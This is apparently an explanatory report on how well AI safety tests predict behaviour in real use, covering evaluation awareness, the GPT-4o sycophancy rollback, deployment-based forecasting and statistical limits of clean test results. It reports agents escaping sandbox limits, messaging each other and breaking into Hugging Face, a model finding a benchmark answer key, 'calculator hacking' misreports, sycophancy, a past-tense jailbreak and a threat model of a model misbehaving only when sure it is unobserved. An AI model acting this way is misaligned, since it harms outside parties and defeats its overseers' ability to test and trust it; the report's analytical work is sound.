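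| Model | Version of the task | Unchanged | Signal weakened | Signal strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | Real | 36% | 29% | 56% |
| QwQ | Hypothetical | 70% | 53% | 85% |
| Qwen3 | Real | 20% | 42% | 22% |
| Qwen3 | Hypothetical | 38% | 68% | 42% |
| Distill-Qwen | Real | 12% | 9% | 28% |
| Distill-Qwen | Hypothetical | 21% | 15% | 40% |

Weakening the signal doubled Qwen3's compliance with the real tasks, so the model may have been complying less because it suspected a test. QwQ and Distill-Qwen became slightly safer, so ordinary tests may overstate the danger they pose. Because evaluation awareness affects models in different directions and by different amounts, developers can't correct all their results by adding a standard margin.

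The unsteered models complied more often with the hypothetical tasks. Forging a transcript from a university that does not exist harms nobody, so a model that takes consequences into account has a good reason to comply more often with the hypothetical version. The difference therefore doesn't necessarily show that the models were gaming the test.

Nayan and colleagues varied the prompts for 35 models without changing their weights. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of harmful requests as originally worded. Adding that a grader would assess the answer reduced compliance to 13.2%, and adding instead that the situation was real reduced it to 12.2%. The two additions had almost the same effect, so the models may simply have been responding to a hint that the answer mattered.

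Anthropic has steered its own models before release and reported the results in *system cards*, which describe a new model and its tests. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* covers experiments that weakened the model's signals of being tested. The researchers used scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, along with longer auditing conversations. Li and colleagues cite this work and the Claude Opus 4.7 card as evidence that such signals affect safety-related behaviour.

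Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that weakening the signals in that model led to "modest increases" in some kinds of misbehaviour. In Opus 4.7, deception rose more under steering than it had in earlier models. Anthropic reports in its card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models, but that this awareness has so far had only modest effects on behaviour. In its September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic still considered the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low.

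Modest effects are reassuring about typical behaviour but less so about rare behaviour, because a rise of one percentage point, from 1% to 2%, doubles the number of incidents. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, argues that Anthropic underestimates evaluation awareness. It also notes that the AI models used as assessors came largely from the same family as the model they assessed, so they may share its blind spots.

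### Why steering may have side effects

A direction in a model's activations that separates tests from real use may also carry information about fiction, danger or formality, since these often accompany tests. In Abdelnabi and Salem's experiment, steering with a probe for "the user is testing me" also changed how often the models remarked that a scenario was fictional. If a steered model misbehaves more, it may be because a belief that it is being tested no longer restrains it, or because the steering has weakened its general caution.

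If belief in a test made Qwen3 safer, weakening the signal should raise compliance and strengthening it should lower compliance. Both changes raised compliance, although strengthening the signal did so only slightly. Simply altering the weights may have weakened the model's refusals, which researchers can check by making equally large changes in random directions. Nayan and colleagues did use random controls when they steered small Gemma models, and found that only the directions linked to testing changed performance on their three tasks.

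Researchers can also check a steering method on a model whose behaviour they have designed, because they know what the method should reveal. Tim Hua and colleagues trained a model to add *type hints*, harmless notes about the kind of data a program uses, when it was in a test but not in real use. When they steered the model towards treating a test as real use, it added fewer of them. This shows that steering can reveal behaviour that depends on whether a model is being tested. But this behaviour was a simple habit taught on purpose, and steering may work less well on tendencies that develop during ordinary training.

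Even when steering succeeds, researchers are testing an altered model, while users get the unaltered one. Someone still has to argue that the two would behave alike in real use.

### What developers can do, and what it costs

The most obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic. Developers can remove exam formatting and obviously fictional names, which takes little effort and, judging by the results on format, probably makes some models less likely to recognise a test. They can also adapt conversations with actual users, which the next section covers. Li and colleagues tried replacing the last few messages in real conversations with new ones from the model under study, but the style of the original model still affected how real the conversation seemed.

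Tests are harder to make realistic when the stakes are higher. Testers can easily imitate a request for help with a spreadsheet, but they can't give a model control of a real power station to see whether it would cause a blackout. A simulation detailed enough for an expert may contain contradictions that a capable model detects. If the scenario makes no sense, the model may also give an uninformative answer, even if it isn't trying to deceive the testers.

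Suppressing the internal signal that a model is being tested is useful when the model recognises even realistic tests, but it requires access to the model's weights or internal activity, which outside evaluators usually lack for commercial models. Training a model to stop mentioning tests would be much worse, because the model could still recognise them without saying so. Abdelnabi and Salem cite research in which training on a model's written reasoning led it to hide its intentions.

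Developers can also keep descriptions of tests out of training data. A model that has never read about a test is less likely to recognise it, and if knowing about tests makes models behave more safely in them, removing that knowledge should make the results more representative. However, researchers publish their tests so that others can check them, and people then discuss the tests online. Developers who filter all of this out may also remove material that helps a model assist with safety research, and new discussions will appear before they train the next model.

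Filtering won't help if a model can infer that it is being tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe an incident on BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, that Anthropic reported in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a question was unusually specific, guessed which benchmark it came from, and found and used the answer key. Li and colleagues also cite evidence that, during training that aimed only to improve its abilities, OpenAI's o3 began to reason about how it was being assessed.

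### Is recognising real use the greater danger?

In 2026 some AI safety researchers argued that developers worry too much about models recognising tests and too little about models recognising real use. A misaligned model that behaves badly unless it notices a test will probably get caught, because it has to notice every test. If it has an independent 80% chance of recognising each test, its chance of recognising all 50 in a set is about 1 in 70,000.

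A more cautious model could behave well whenever it was unsure, and misbehave only when it was confident that the situation was real. It would pass every test that it didn't confidently mistake for a real situation, even if it couldn't tell that it was being tested. Recognising even 1% of important situations as real could be enough for it to cause serious harm. On this argument, more realistic tests help but can't solve the problem, because real use will always include some details that testers can't imitate.

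The argument shows that tests can be untrustworthy even when models can't identify them, contrary to a common assumption. Average detection scores are also not enough, because two models with the same score of 0.76 could differ in an important way. One could be slightly unsure about everything, while the other could be certain about a few real situations and guess about the rest. Only the second model could follow the cautious policy.

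One objection is that, to follow this policy, a model would need a lasting aim that conflicts with its developers' aims, and would have to act on it consistently across conversations that may share no memory. If it plans this in its written reasoning, developers may notice. Proponents reply that training could favour cautious behaviour without any explicit plan, because developers correct the misbehaviour they detect and miss the rest. That is possible, but the experiments on evaluation awareness don't show that it has happened. Leading models can describe the cautious policy when asked how a misaligned AI might act, but this is not evidence that they follow it.

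It is also unclear how often a model can confidently and correctly recognise that a situation is real. Most detection studies report averages over all their transcripts, and many real conversations are short and could easily have come from a test. Researchers could measure this by asking models for the probability that each transcript is real, then checking whether the most confident answers are correct.

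The proponents also point out that a test may miss rare misbehaviour even if the model can't tell tests from real use. A model that misbehaves once in 10,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 tests in a row, but would misbehave about 100 times in a million real conversations. This is a problem of sample size, and it applies equally to accidental and deliberate errors. Developers can deal with part of it by monitoring real use and limiting what a model can do where a single bad action could do serious harm. Those limits protect people whether or not the model recognises that the situation is real.

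## What deployment has shown that AI tests missed

After a company releases a model, its records contain real requests in the proportions users make them, so the company can measure how often the model goes wrong. Testers can't measure this with a benchmark, because they choose the prompts themselves.

But the company can count only the failures somebody detects. A user has no reason to complain about wrong medical advice if they believe it. OpenAI had AI models review millions of real conversations. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, the company's published account of how its models should behave. The reviewing models also flagged failures that users apparently had not noticed. Complaints therefore probably understate the number of failures. However, AI reviewers also make mistakes, and for most conversations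 nobody has the ground truth to correct them.

Records of ordinary use also lack a comparison group. If users seem more distressed after an update, the update may have upset them, or the product may have attracted different users. A company can avoid this problem by first giving the new version to a random sample of users. Outsiders usually see only what the company decides to publish. Bengio and colleagues report that a lack of incident reporting and monitoring makes it hard to assess how well safety practices work.

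### The evaluation gap

The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) uses the term *evaluation gap* for the failure of pre-release tests to predict reliably how useful or dangerous a model will be after release. Benchmarks often make models look more useful than they turn out to be, as METR found with code that passed its tests. Testers can also miss dangerous abilities, especially if a model recognises that it is being tested.

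Many benchmarks don't measure the ability they are named for. A model can often answer a multiple-choice question using a shortcut that wouldn't help with an open-ended one, or it may have seen the answers in training. Testers also can't foresee every way that people will use a model. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers got past models' safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense.

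Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models. Bengio and colleagues infer that some harms appear only during deployment, but the study is better evidence that standard benchmarks are too narrow. The researchers found these errors in an experiment, so developers could find them before release with suitable tests.

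A medical study cited by Bengio and colleagues comes closer to real use. Models with strong benchmark scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers in a set of more than 300,000 real interactions. Bengio and colleagues don't say how many, so a reader can't tell whether the benchmark was misleading or the failures were as rare as the scores implied.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become too *sycophantic*, meaning that its answers were aimed at pleasing users even when this was bad for them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

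During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model to produce more high-scoring answers. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. This and other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

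OpenAI then tested the model on fixed sets of prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests focused on harm that malicious users might cause and on sensitive topics such as suicide. None of its release checks tested for sycophancy, although employees had discussed the risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec had a section against sycophancy.

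Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an *A/B test*, in which it gave a small number of ChatGPT users the new version and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. Those who got the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI had to choose between these results and the testers' unease, and it released the update.

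Users found that ChatGPT praised almost any idea they shared. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), people reported that it even supported delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

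The A/B test had about as much ecological validity as a test can have, because people were using the real product for their own purposes. It failed because it had poor construct validity. OpenAI wanted to know whether the model was good for people, but it measured whether they liked it. Ratings were an especially weak check because OpenAI had also used them in training, and users are likely to approve of a model trained to win their approval, whatever else it has learned.

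The episode doesn't show how many people the update harmed or which training change was responsible. To identify that change, OpenAI would have to train versions of the model with and without each change and compare them.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release checks. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if the A/B test looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' judgment. It planned to let some users volunteer to try certain models early, and to announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

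A sycophancy test can catch only a failure that OpenAI already knows about. Testers' judgment might reveal failures that nobody has named yet. But if testers often have doubts about updates that turn out well, the company will either hold back good models or start ignoring the doubts, and one failure isn't enough to tell how often that would happen.

### Rebuilding tests from real conversations

OpenAI has since developed tests that use real users' messages, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying information and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The unreleased model writes the next reply. Other AI models then search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and count the known kinds. The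 researchers treat the rate of each known kind as a forecast of its rate after release. Once the new model is released, they repeat the count on real conversations with it.

Because this method uses a random sample, each type of request appears in roughly the right proportion, and the developer doesn't have to reweight results by guessing how common each type is. However, the sample Williams and colleagues used, about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, isn't fully representative because it excluded business customers, people who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and conversations with attached files.

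They also checked whether the rebuilt conversations seemed real to a model. They gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They counted how often its written reasoning mentioned a test of its alignment, or discussed how someone was grading or overseeing it.

| Source of the conversation | Model called it a test when asked | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | Reasoning discussed grading or oversight |
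|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Rebuilt conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

By these measures, the rebuilt conversations were far more realistic than ordinary tests. But in this comparison GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had begun itself. Before a release, the new model has to continue conversations an older one began. Li and colleagues found that a model's style affects how real a transcript seems, so the rebuilt conversations might seem somewhat less realistic to the new model.

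The tests could also have revealed a misbehaviour that OpenAI's earlier checks missed. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information, which the researchers call *calculator hacking*. Their automated review found this behaviour when they later applied their method to GPT-5.1. They say the review would have found it before release, but they describe the result as limited evidence because it concerns a single, fairly common misbehaviour.

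### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. They fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates, but they had revised the method after the model's release, so these were not strictly advance forecasts. They also applied the method retrospectively to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

Across the three models, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some misbehaviours are much more common than others in every model, so someone who knew only which ones were usually common could also get a high correlation.

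Predicting what will change is harder. The researchers compared their method with OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that have caused trouble before. In 13 cases where the rate of some prohibited content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the new method correctly predicted the direction of the change 12 times and the existing tests 7 times, about as often as guessing would.

The new method did not clearly beat the much simpler assumption that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Its predictions were closer in 11 of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, but its average score was no better. It did better in eight of the 11 categories whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. However, a developer can't know before release which categories those will be. Selecting them afterwards also favours the new method, since the assumption of no change is bound to be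 wrong about them.

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, the misbehaviour the method had found in GPT-5.1. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced most of their largest errors to technical differences between the test and the product, not to changes in what users asked. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. OpenAI says it has since fixed the problem it suspects was mainly responsible.

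Like other tests, this method is likely to miss very rare failures, such as one that happens once in 10 million conversations. Old conversations also can't show what people will ask a model to do once it has new abilities.

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's records, so Williams and colleagues repeated the work with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Estimates with that much error can still distinguish a common misbehaviour from a rare one, but they usually can't show whether a new model is slightly worse than the last.

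Agents are harder to test in this way because they edit files and send requests to other systems. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm the developer is trying to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another AI model imitate those systems' responses, using copies of the original code and records of earlier responses. When a judging model had to choose between a real and an imitated continuation, it picked the imitation 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But the judge and the imitator were both GPT-5.4, and the researchers had used that judge to improve the imitation, so another model might notice flaws that this one missed.

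### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI used a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well several models could break into software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got around both restrictions, exchanged messages and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for solutions to their test tasks, and they obtained passwords and a limited amount of private data.

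OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible. Most had already found the right answer by cheating but, judging by their messages, expected the scoring to require more. They were wrong about OpenAI's version of the test, so the attack did not improve their scores.

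Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He may be right, but the attack on Hugging Face was still real. A mistaken belief that everything was simulated cannot fully explain what happened, because one agent noted in its written reasoning that Hugging Face was a third party and called the attack "arguably unauthorized", then kept trying to find a solution.

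OpenAI had evidence of the problem well before the attack. An agent first left a message for other agents on May 12, and later that month an OpenAI team noticed messages and unauthorised internet access. When the agents' activity caused an outage in July, the people leading the response didn't know that the agents had set up a message board. They repaired the system, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also got into other outside organisations' systems.

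Two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis in August. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to examine only July 7 to 13. That week included the attack on Hugging Face but not the warnings in May or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. For those periods, the public depends much more on OpenAI's account of its own mistakes.

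At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, some of which dated back to April. Testers may therefore wrongly believe that a setting is simulated or sealed off, and misbehaviour they meant only to measure can then harm people outside the test.

The UK's AI Security Institute gave agents live internet access in 122 test runs and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them, or about 8% of runs. Unlike a report of a single incident, this result includes the runs in which nothing went wrong. But the rate applies to the tasks and permissions the institute chose, and would probably differ for people using agents to book travel or tidy a spreadsheet.

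The Hugging Face attack is even less informative about ordinary use. OpenAI had told the agents to break into software, relaxed its safeguards and set some tasks that may have had no solution. The agents most responsible also used an unusually large amount of reasoning and ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release. However, agents running another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, copied some of Hugging Face's private test data into a public dataset, so the problem was not limited to one experimental model.

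OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) claims that the safeguards in its products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. If so, a customer's agent would be less likely to get as far. But OpenAI made this claim after it knew what to look for, and detecting an attack does not necessarily stop it in time.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of properties that could lead people to lose control of AI, including strategic deception and a model's ability to copy itself. They rated none of the studies high on external validity and concluded that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence rather than the probability of the event. They also suggest that, for the most dangerous properties, it may be impossible to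 run an experiment that is both responsible and realistic enough to provide stronger evidence.

The studies covered models available up to mid-2025, so they provide no direct evidence about the agents that attacked Hugging Face. That attack had the realism that the experiments lacked, but it had no controls, so nobody can tell from it whether the agents would have stayed within bounds if every task had been solvable or if they had been unable to exchange messages. Researchers could vary these conditions one at a time in a properly sealed system, but they would then have to show that agents behave the same way there as on the open internet.

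## How test results become safety claims about AI systems

One genuine failure shows that an AI system can fail, but a set of tests without failures supports a claim of safety only under further assumptions. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during tests, the break-in disproved any claim that they would never attack an outside company. If the same tests had ended without an attack, that result by itself would not have shown that the agents were safe.

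A grader may mark a harmless answer as harmful, so testers should reproduce a failure before relying on it. Even a reproduced failure doesn't show how often the system will fail in use.

### What 300 clean tests can rule out

Suppose a model passes 300 tests that are independent of one another and resemble real use. If the model fails at a rate *p*, its chance of passing all 300 is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so statisticians call 1% the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. A good approximation for any large number of clean tests, *n*, is:

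upper limit ≈ 3 / *n*

If people use the model a million times a day, a 1% failure rate means 10,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests can't rule out 10,000. To rule out more than one failure a day, the developer would need about three million clean tests.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives three conditions for inferring safety in use from test results. Testers must run enough tests to detect the failures that matter, the tests must represent the conditions of use, and the model's good behaviour must extend beyond the items tested.

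A model with rare failures can easily pass, as the table shows. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined has 2,100.

| True failure rate | Failures in a million uses | Chance of passing 520 tests | Chance of passing 2,100 tests | Chance of passing 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
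| 0.1% | 1,000 | 59% | 12% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 95% | 81% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

Kaur disagrees with critics who consider safety benchmarks nearly worthless. A model that fails 0.5% of the time is almost 14 times as likely to pass all 520 tests as one that fails 1% of the time, so passing them all is good evidence for the lower rate. But if the two rates are 0.05% and 0.1%, the safer model is only 1.3 times as likely to pass them all, and the result barely distinguishes the two.

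Kaur also calculates that, when deciding between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean result on 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single failure. A model with the higher rate would fail about five times in 520 tests, and one with the lower rate two or three times. A single failure therefore also favours the lower rate, though less strongly than no failures would. A single failure still proves that the model can fail, which Kaur treats as a separate question.

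These calculations assume that each prompt is an independent test, but benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template. Suppose 300 prompts come from 12 templates, with 25 prompts each, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.1. A standard correction treats the 300 prompts as about 88 independent tests, which raises the upper limit from 1% to roughly 3.4%.

### When the tests don't resemble use

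The upper limit on the failure rate applies only to the kind of prompts the testers sampled. Suppose they write every prompt in English, but a tenth of real requests are in other languages, and the model fails 30% of those. It could pass any number of English tests and still fail 3% of the time in use, or 30,000 times a day if it receives a million requests daily. More English tests would lower the limit, but it would still apply only to English prompts.

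Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure of shared wording, benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries. Part of this difference may exist because the benchmarks are narrow, while real queries are varied and may not resemble one another much either. The queries also came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show whether the benchmarks resemble requests from people trying to cause harm. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that researchers could use to check this.

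Tests that differ from real use can still support a safety claim if they are harder than real use. If testers push a model towards failure more strongly than users ever would, its failure rate in the tests is a reasonable upper limit for its failure rate in use. But the developer has to show that the tests are harder in the ways that matter. A test full of hostile requests may be easier than ordinary use for an agent that causes trouble only after working for many hours.

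The third condition can fail even when the tests cover the right subjects. A model may have learned to refuse certain phrases without learning to avoid the harm, as when researchers got past safety training by putting requests in the past tense. Kaur therefore recommends that developers report whether a model behaves consistently when testers reword a request, and how it handles types of attack the developer did not have in advance.

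Skilled testers can learn more from a few attempts than from thousands of fixed prompts. Suppose an expert team can make 90% of unsafe models misbehave, but only 10% of acceptable ones. The team is then nine times as likely to fail with an acceptable model as with an unsafe one. If it could make 85% of acceptable models misbehave, it would be only 1.5 times as likely to fail with an acceptable model, so a high success rate does not by itself make an attack a good test.

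To estimate these percentages, testers need models they already know to be unsafe or acceptable. Kaur says developers routinely build reference models with dangerous abilities, but almost none report how often their tests detect those abilities. Even a good detection rate may not apply to a new model that recognises the test and hides what it can do. If an expert sends a model a hundred prompts, testers have to count them all as one trial, because the expert chooses each prompt in response to earlier answers.

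### From test results to a release decision

Large AI developers publish frameworks that set out which results should trigger stronger safeguards or stop a release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's progress into research in sealed environments, use by employees and wider release. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

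OpenAI says its new requirements give it "greater confidence to safely move forward". For the research stage, this confidence depends heavily on containment. OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to escape. OpenAI can close any gaps they find, but finding none is evidence that containment works only if the models would probably have found a gap that existed. OpenAI could check this by leaving known gaps in a copy of the system and counting how many the models find.

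For employee use, OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour. Before more employees could use a model called Astra, OpenAI introduced a mandatory alignment test, which checks whether the model acts as its developers intend. It also began monitoring the model's full records, including its written reasoning. Passing the test is evidence about the situations it covers, and monitoring can reveal failures in situations the testers did not think of.

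OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed in new ways during limited internal use. The company's pre-deployment tests had missed these failures, so it paused access and built new tests from them. OpenAI now says that tests should match the length of real tasks as well as their mix. It also reports that when models improved on the new tests, they behaved more safely in use. If this holds for later models, it is better evidence for the tests than their realistic appearance. But OpenAI also changed the model's training and added monitoring, so the new tests may not explain all of the improvement.

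System cards contain broader claims. In its card for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, Anthropic concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low. Even a very large number of tests without a failure could not establish this alone, since one catastrophe in millions of uses would be too many. The conclusion also needs evidence about what the model can do, what it would have access to, and whether people would notice harmful behavior and stop it in time.

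Even a simple number in a model card can be hard to interpret. Kaur examines the card for Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, which reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. The 95% confidence interval is 0.33% to 3.09% of prompts. But users receive individual responses, and Anthropic had sampled five for each prompt. If Anthropic flagged a prompt whenever at least one response was harmful, the published count shows only that between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful (0.24% to 1.2%). This count was still more informative than most results. In nine such documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result with exact numbers of both failures and tests.

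### Safety cases

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe *safety cases* as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers have long used them in industries where failures can kill people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

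For example, a developer might claim that a coding agent is acceptably safe for employees to use. The developer could divide this into smaller claims: the agent cannot reach outside systems, a monitor will notice if it tries, and staff can stop it before it does serious damage. Each claim would then need its own evidence and assumptions. A reviewer could look for analytical gaps in the argument, much as a judge does with expert testimony.

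The connections between the claims need evidence too. Suppose the agent gets through the first barrier in 1% of attempts, and the monitor misses 1% of attempts. If these failures are independent, the agent gets past both in one attempt in 10,000. But if whatever gets it through the barrier also hides it from the monitor, it could get past both in nearly one attempt in 100. Testing each safeguard separately would not show whether the failures are independent.

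In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the company called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines did not require a training run to stop if it lacked a safety case. They also recommended measuring whether models recognise tests, and setting thresholds that would block further progress.

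By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. These should make the company's reasoning easier to check if someone independent can see them. A developer that writes and judges its own safety case can choose claims that are easy to support and leave out situations that are hard to test.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose *systemic risks*, such as helping people build biological weapons or escaping human control. Companies can use a voluntary code to show how they comply. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set out the code's safety and security requirements in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*.

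The Code requires external validity. Under Appendix 3.1, companies that sign must conduct evaluations with "high scientific and technical rigour", ensuring "internal validity", "external validity" and "reproducibility". This standard applies to the full risk assessment before release, but not to the simpler tests companies can run during development.

Appendix 3.2 sets more specific requirements related to external validity. Testers must match the skill of the people who might misuse the model and the conditions in which the company expects others to use it, including the model's tools. If customers will give an agent a web browser and several hours to work, a short test without a browser would not meet this requirement. Testers must also minimise the risk that the model deliberately underperforms.

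The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares reports on models from eight developers against these rules. Its examples of good practice include setting flexible limits on how much text a model can produce in cybersecurity tests, and counting a task as solved if the model succeeds in any of five attempts. A model with a 30% chance of success on each independent attempt has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five, which is the more relevant figure if an attacker can keep trying.

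Under the Code, evaluators should also have enough time, usually at least 20 business days, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Companies must bring in independent evaluators unless they can't find qualified ones or the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that already counts as safe.

To use the second exemption, a company must show that the new model scores no higher on suitable benchmarks, apart from increases too small to matter. It also must not foresee any materially different risk scenarios or know of any differences that would materially increase the risk. The exemption saves companies from repeating work on a model that has barely changed. But benchmark scores can fail to reveal important differences in behaviour, as they did when researchers trained models to sound warm and the models began to give more unsafe advice. The exemption also removes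 the requirement to hire an independent evaluator, who might find a difference the company did not foresee.

OpenAI (2026) published a document in May explaining how its practices align with the Code and with California's law on frontier AI. Under the Code's own terms, signing it does not prove compliance with the AI Act. Pre-release tests are not final under the Code, because companies must continue to monitor the model and take account of serious incidents after release.

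### Limiting claims to what the evidence supports

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a way to decide which safety claims still hold when a model behaves differently in tests than in use. They sort claims by how the difference affects them.

| Claim from a test | If behaviour differs between tests and use |
|---|---|
| The model can do this | Still true for the conditions tested |
| The failure rate in use is no higher than in the test | Supported if the test makes failures more likely than use does |
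| The failure rate in use is about 5% | Weaker, and may support only a range or a limit |
| The failure rate in use is below 10% | May be false even if the test rate was well below 10% |

In an example from Vishwarupe and colleagues, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and its developer claims that it schemes at most 10% of the time in real use. If being tested suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 25% and the claim is false. The 20-point figure is invented, and a developer would have to estimate the real difference by making tests more realistic or altering the model's internal signals. Both methods have weaknesses. If nobody can estimate the difference, Vishwarupe and colleagues classify the claim as undetermined. The rule is sensible, though it could leave many of the most important claims undetermined.

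Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies behind claims about loss of control. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured the intended property, covered its full scope and applied outside the experiment. A study graded insufficient on any of these criteria counted only as "speculative". They rated the evidence for strategic deception "weakly plausible", and the evidence that AI systems can copy themselves "speculative", because the two available studies had opposite results.

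The grades depend partly on judgment. Uuk and colleagues rated situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, "weakly implausible". Stricter scoring would have made the rating "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could have made it "weakly plausible". The grades also go out of date. Later experiments found that leading models can often distinguish tests from real use, which is one form of situational awareness. Each grade should therefore be dated as well as explained.

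Neither method works if developers leave out basic details of their tests. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) propose a standard record of what a test measured, how the testers ran it and who reported the result. They applied it to about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test was missing. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results.

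When several organisations reported the same measure, their results differed by more than Reuel and colleagues' 5% threshold in about half the cases. This is a good reason to seek a second report, although the organisations may have used different settings. The audit covers benchmarks in general, not only safety tests. It draws on a shared database, so some of the missing details may be in the original reports.

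Better records would make tests easier to check, but would not require anyone to narrow a claim. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) proposes a "Validity Case" that would add this requirement. The paper covers AI judgments about people, such as a prediction that a job applicant will soon quit if hired. An employer would have to state the claim it relies on and show that the evidence supports it. If the evidence falls short, the employer would have to find more, withdraw the claim, limit its use or reconsider the decisions it affected. AI developers could apply the same rule when deciding whether to release a system. For instance, a company that has tested an agent only without internet access could release it only with that restriction.

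### Deciding before the evidence is complete

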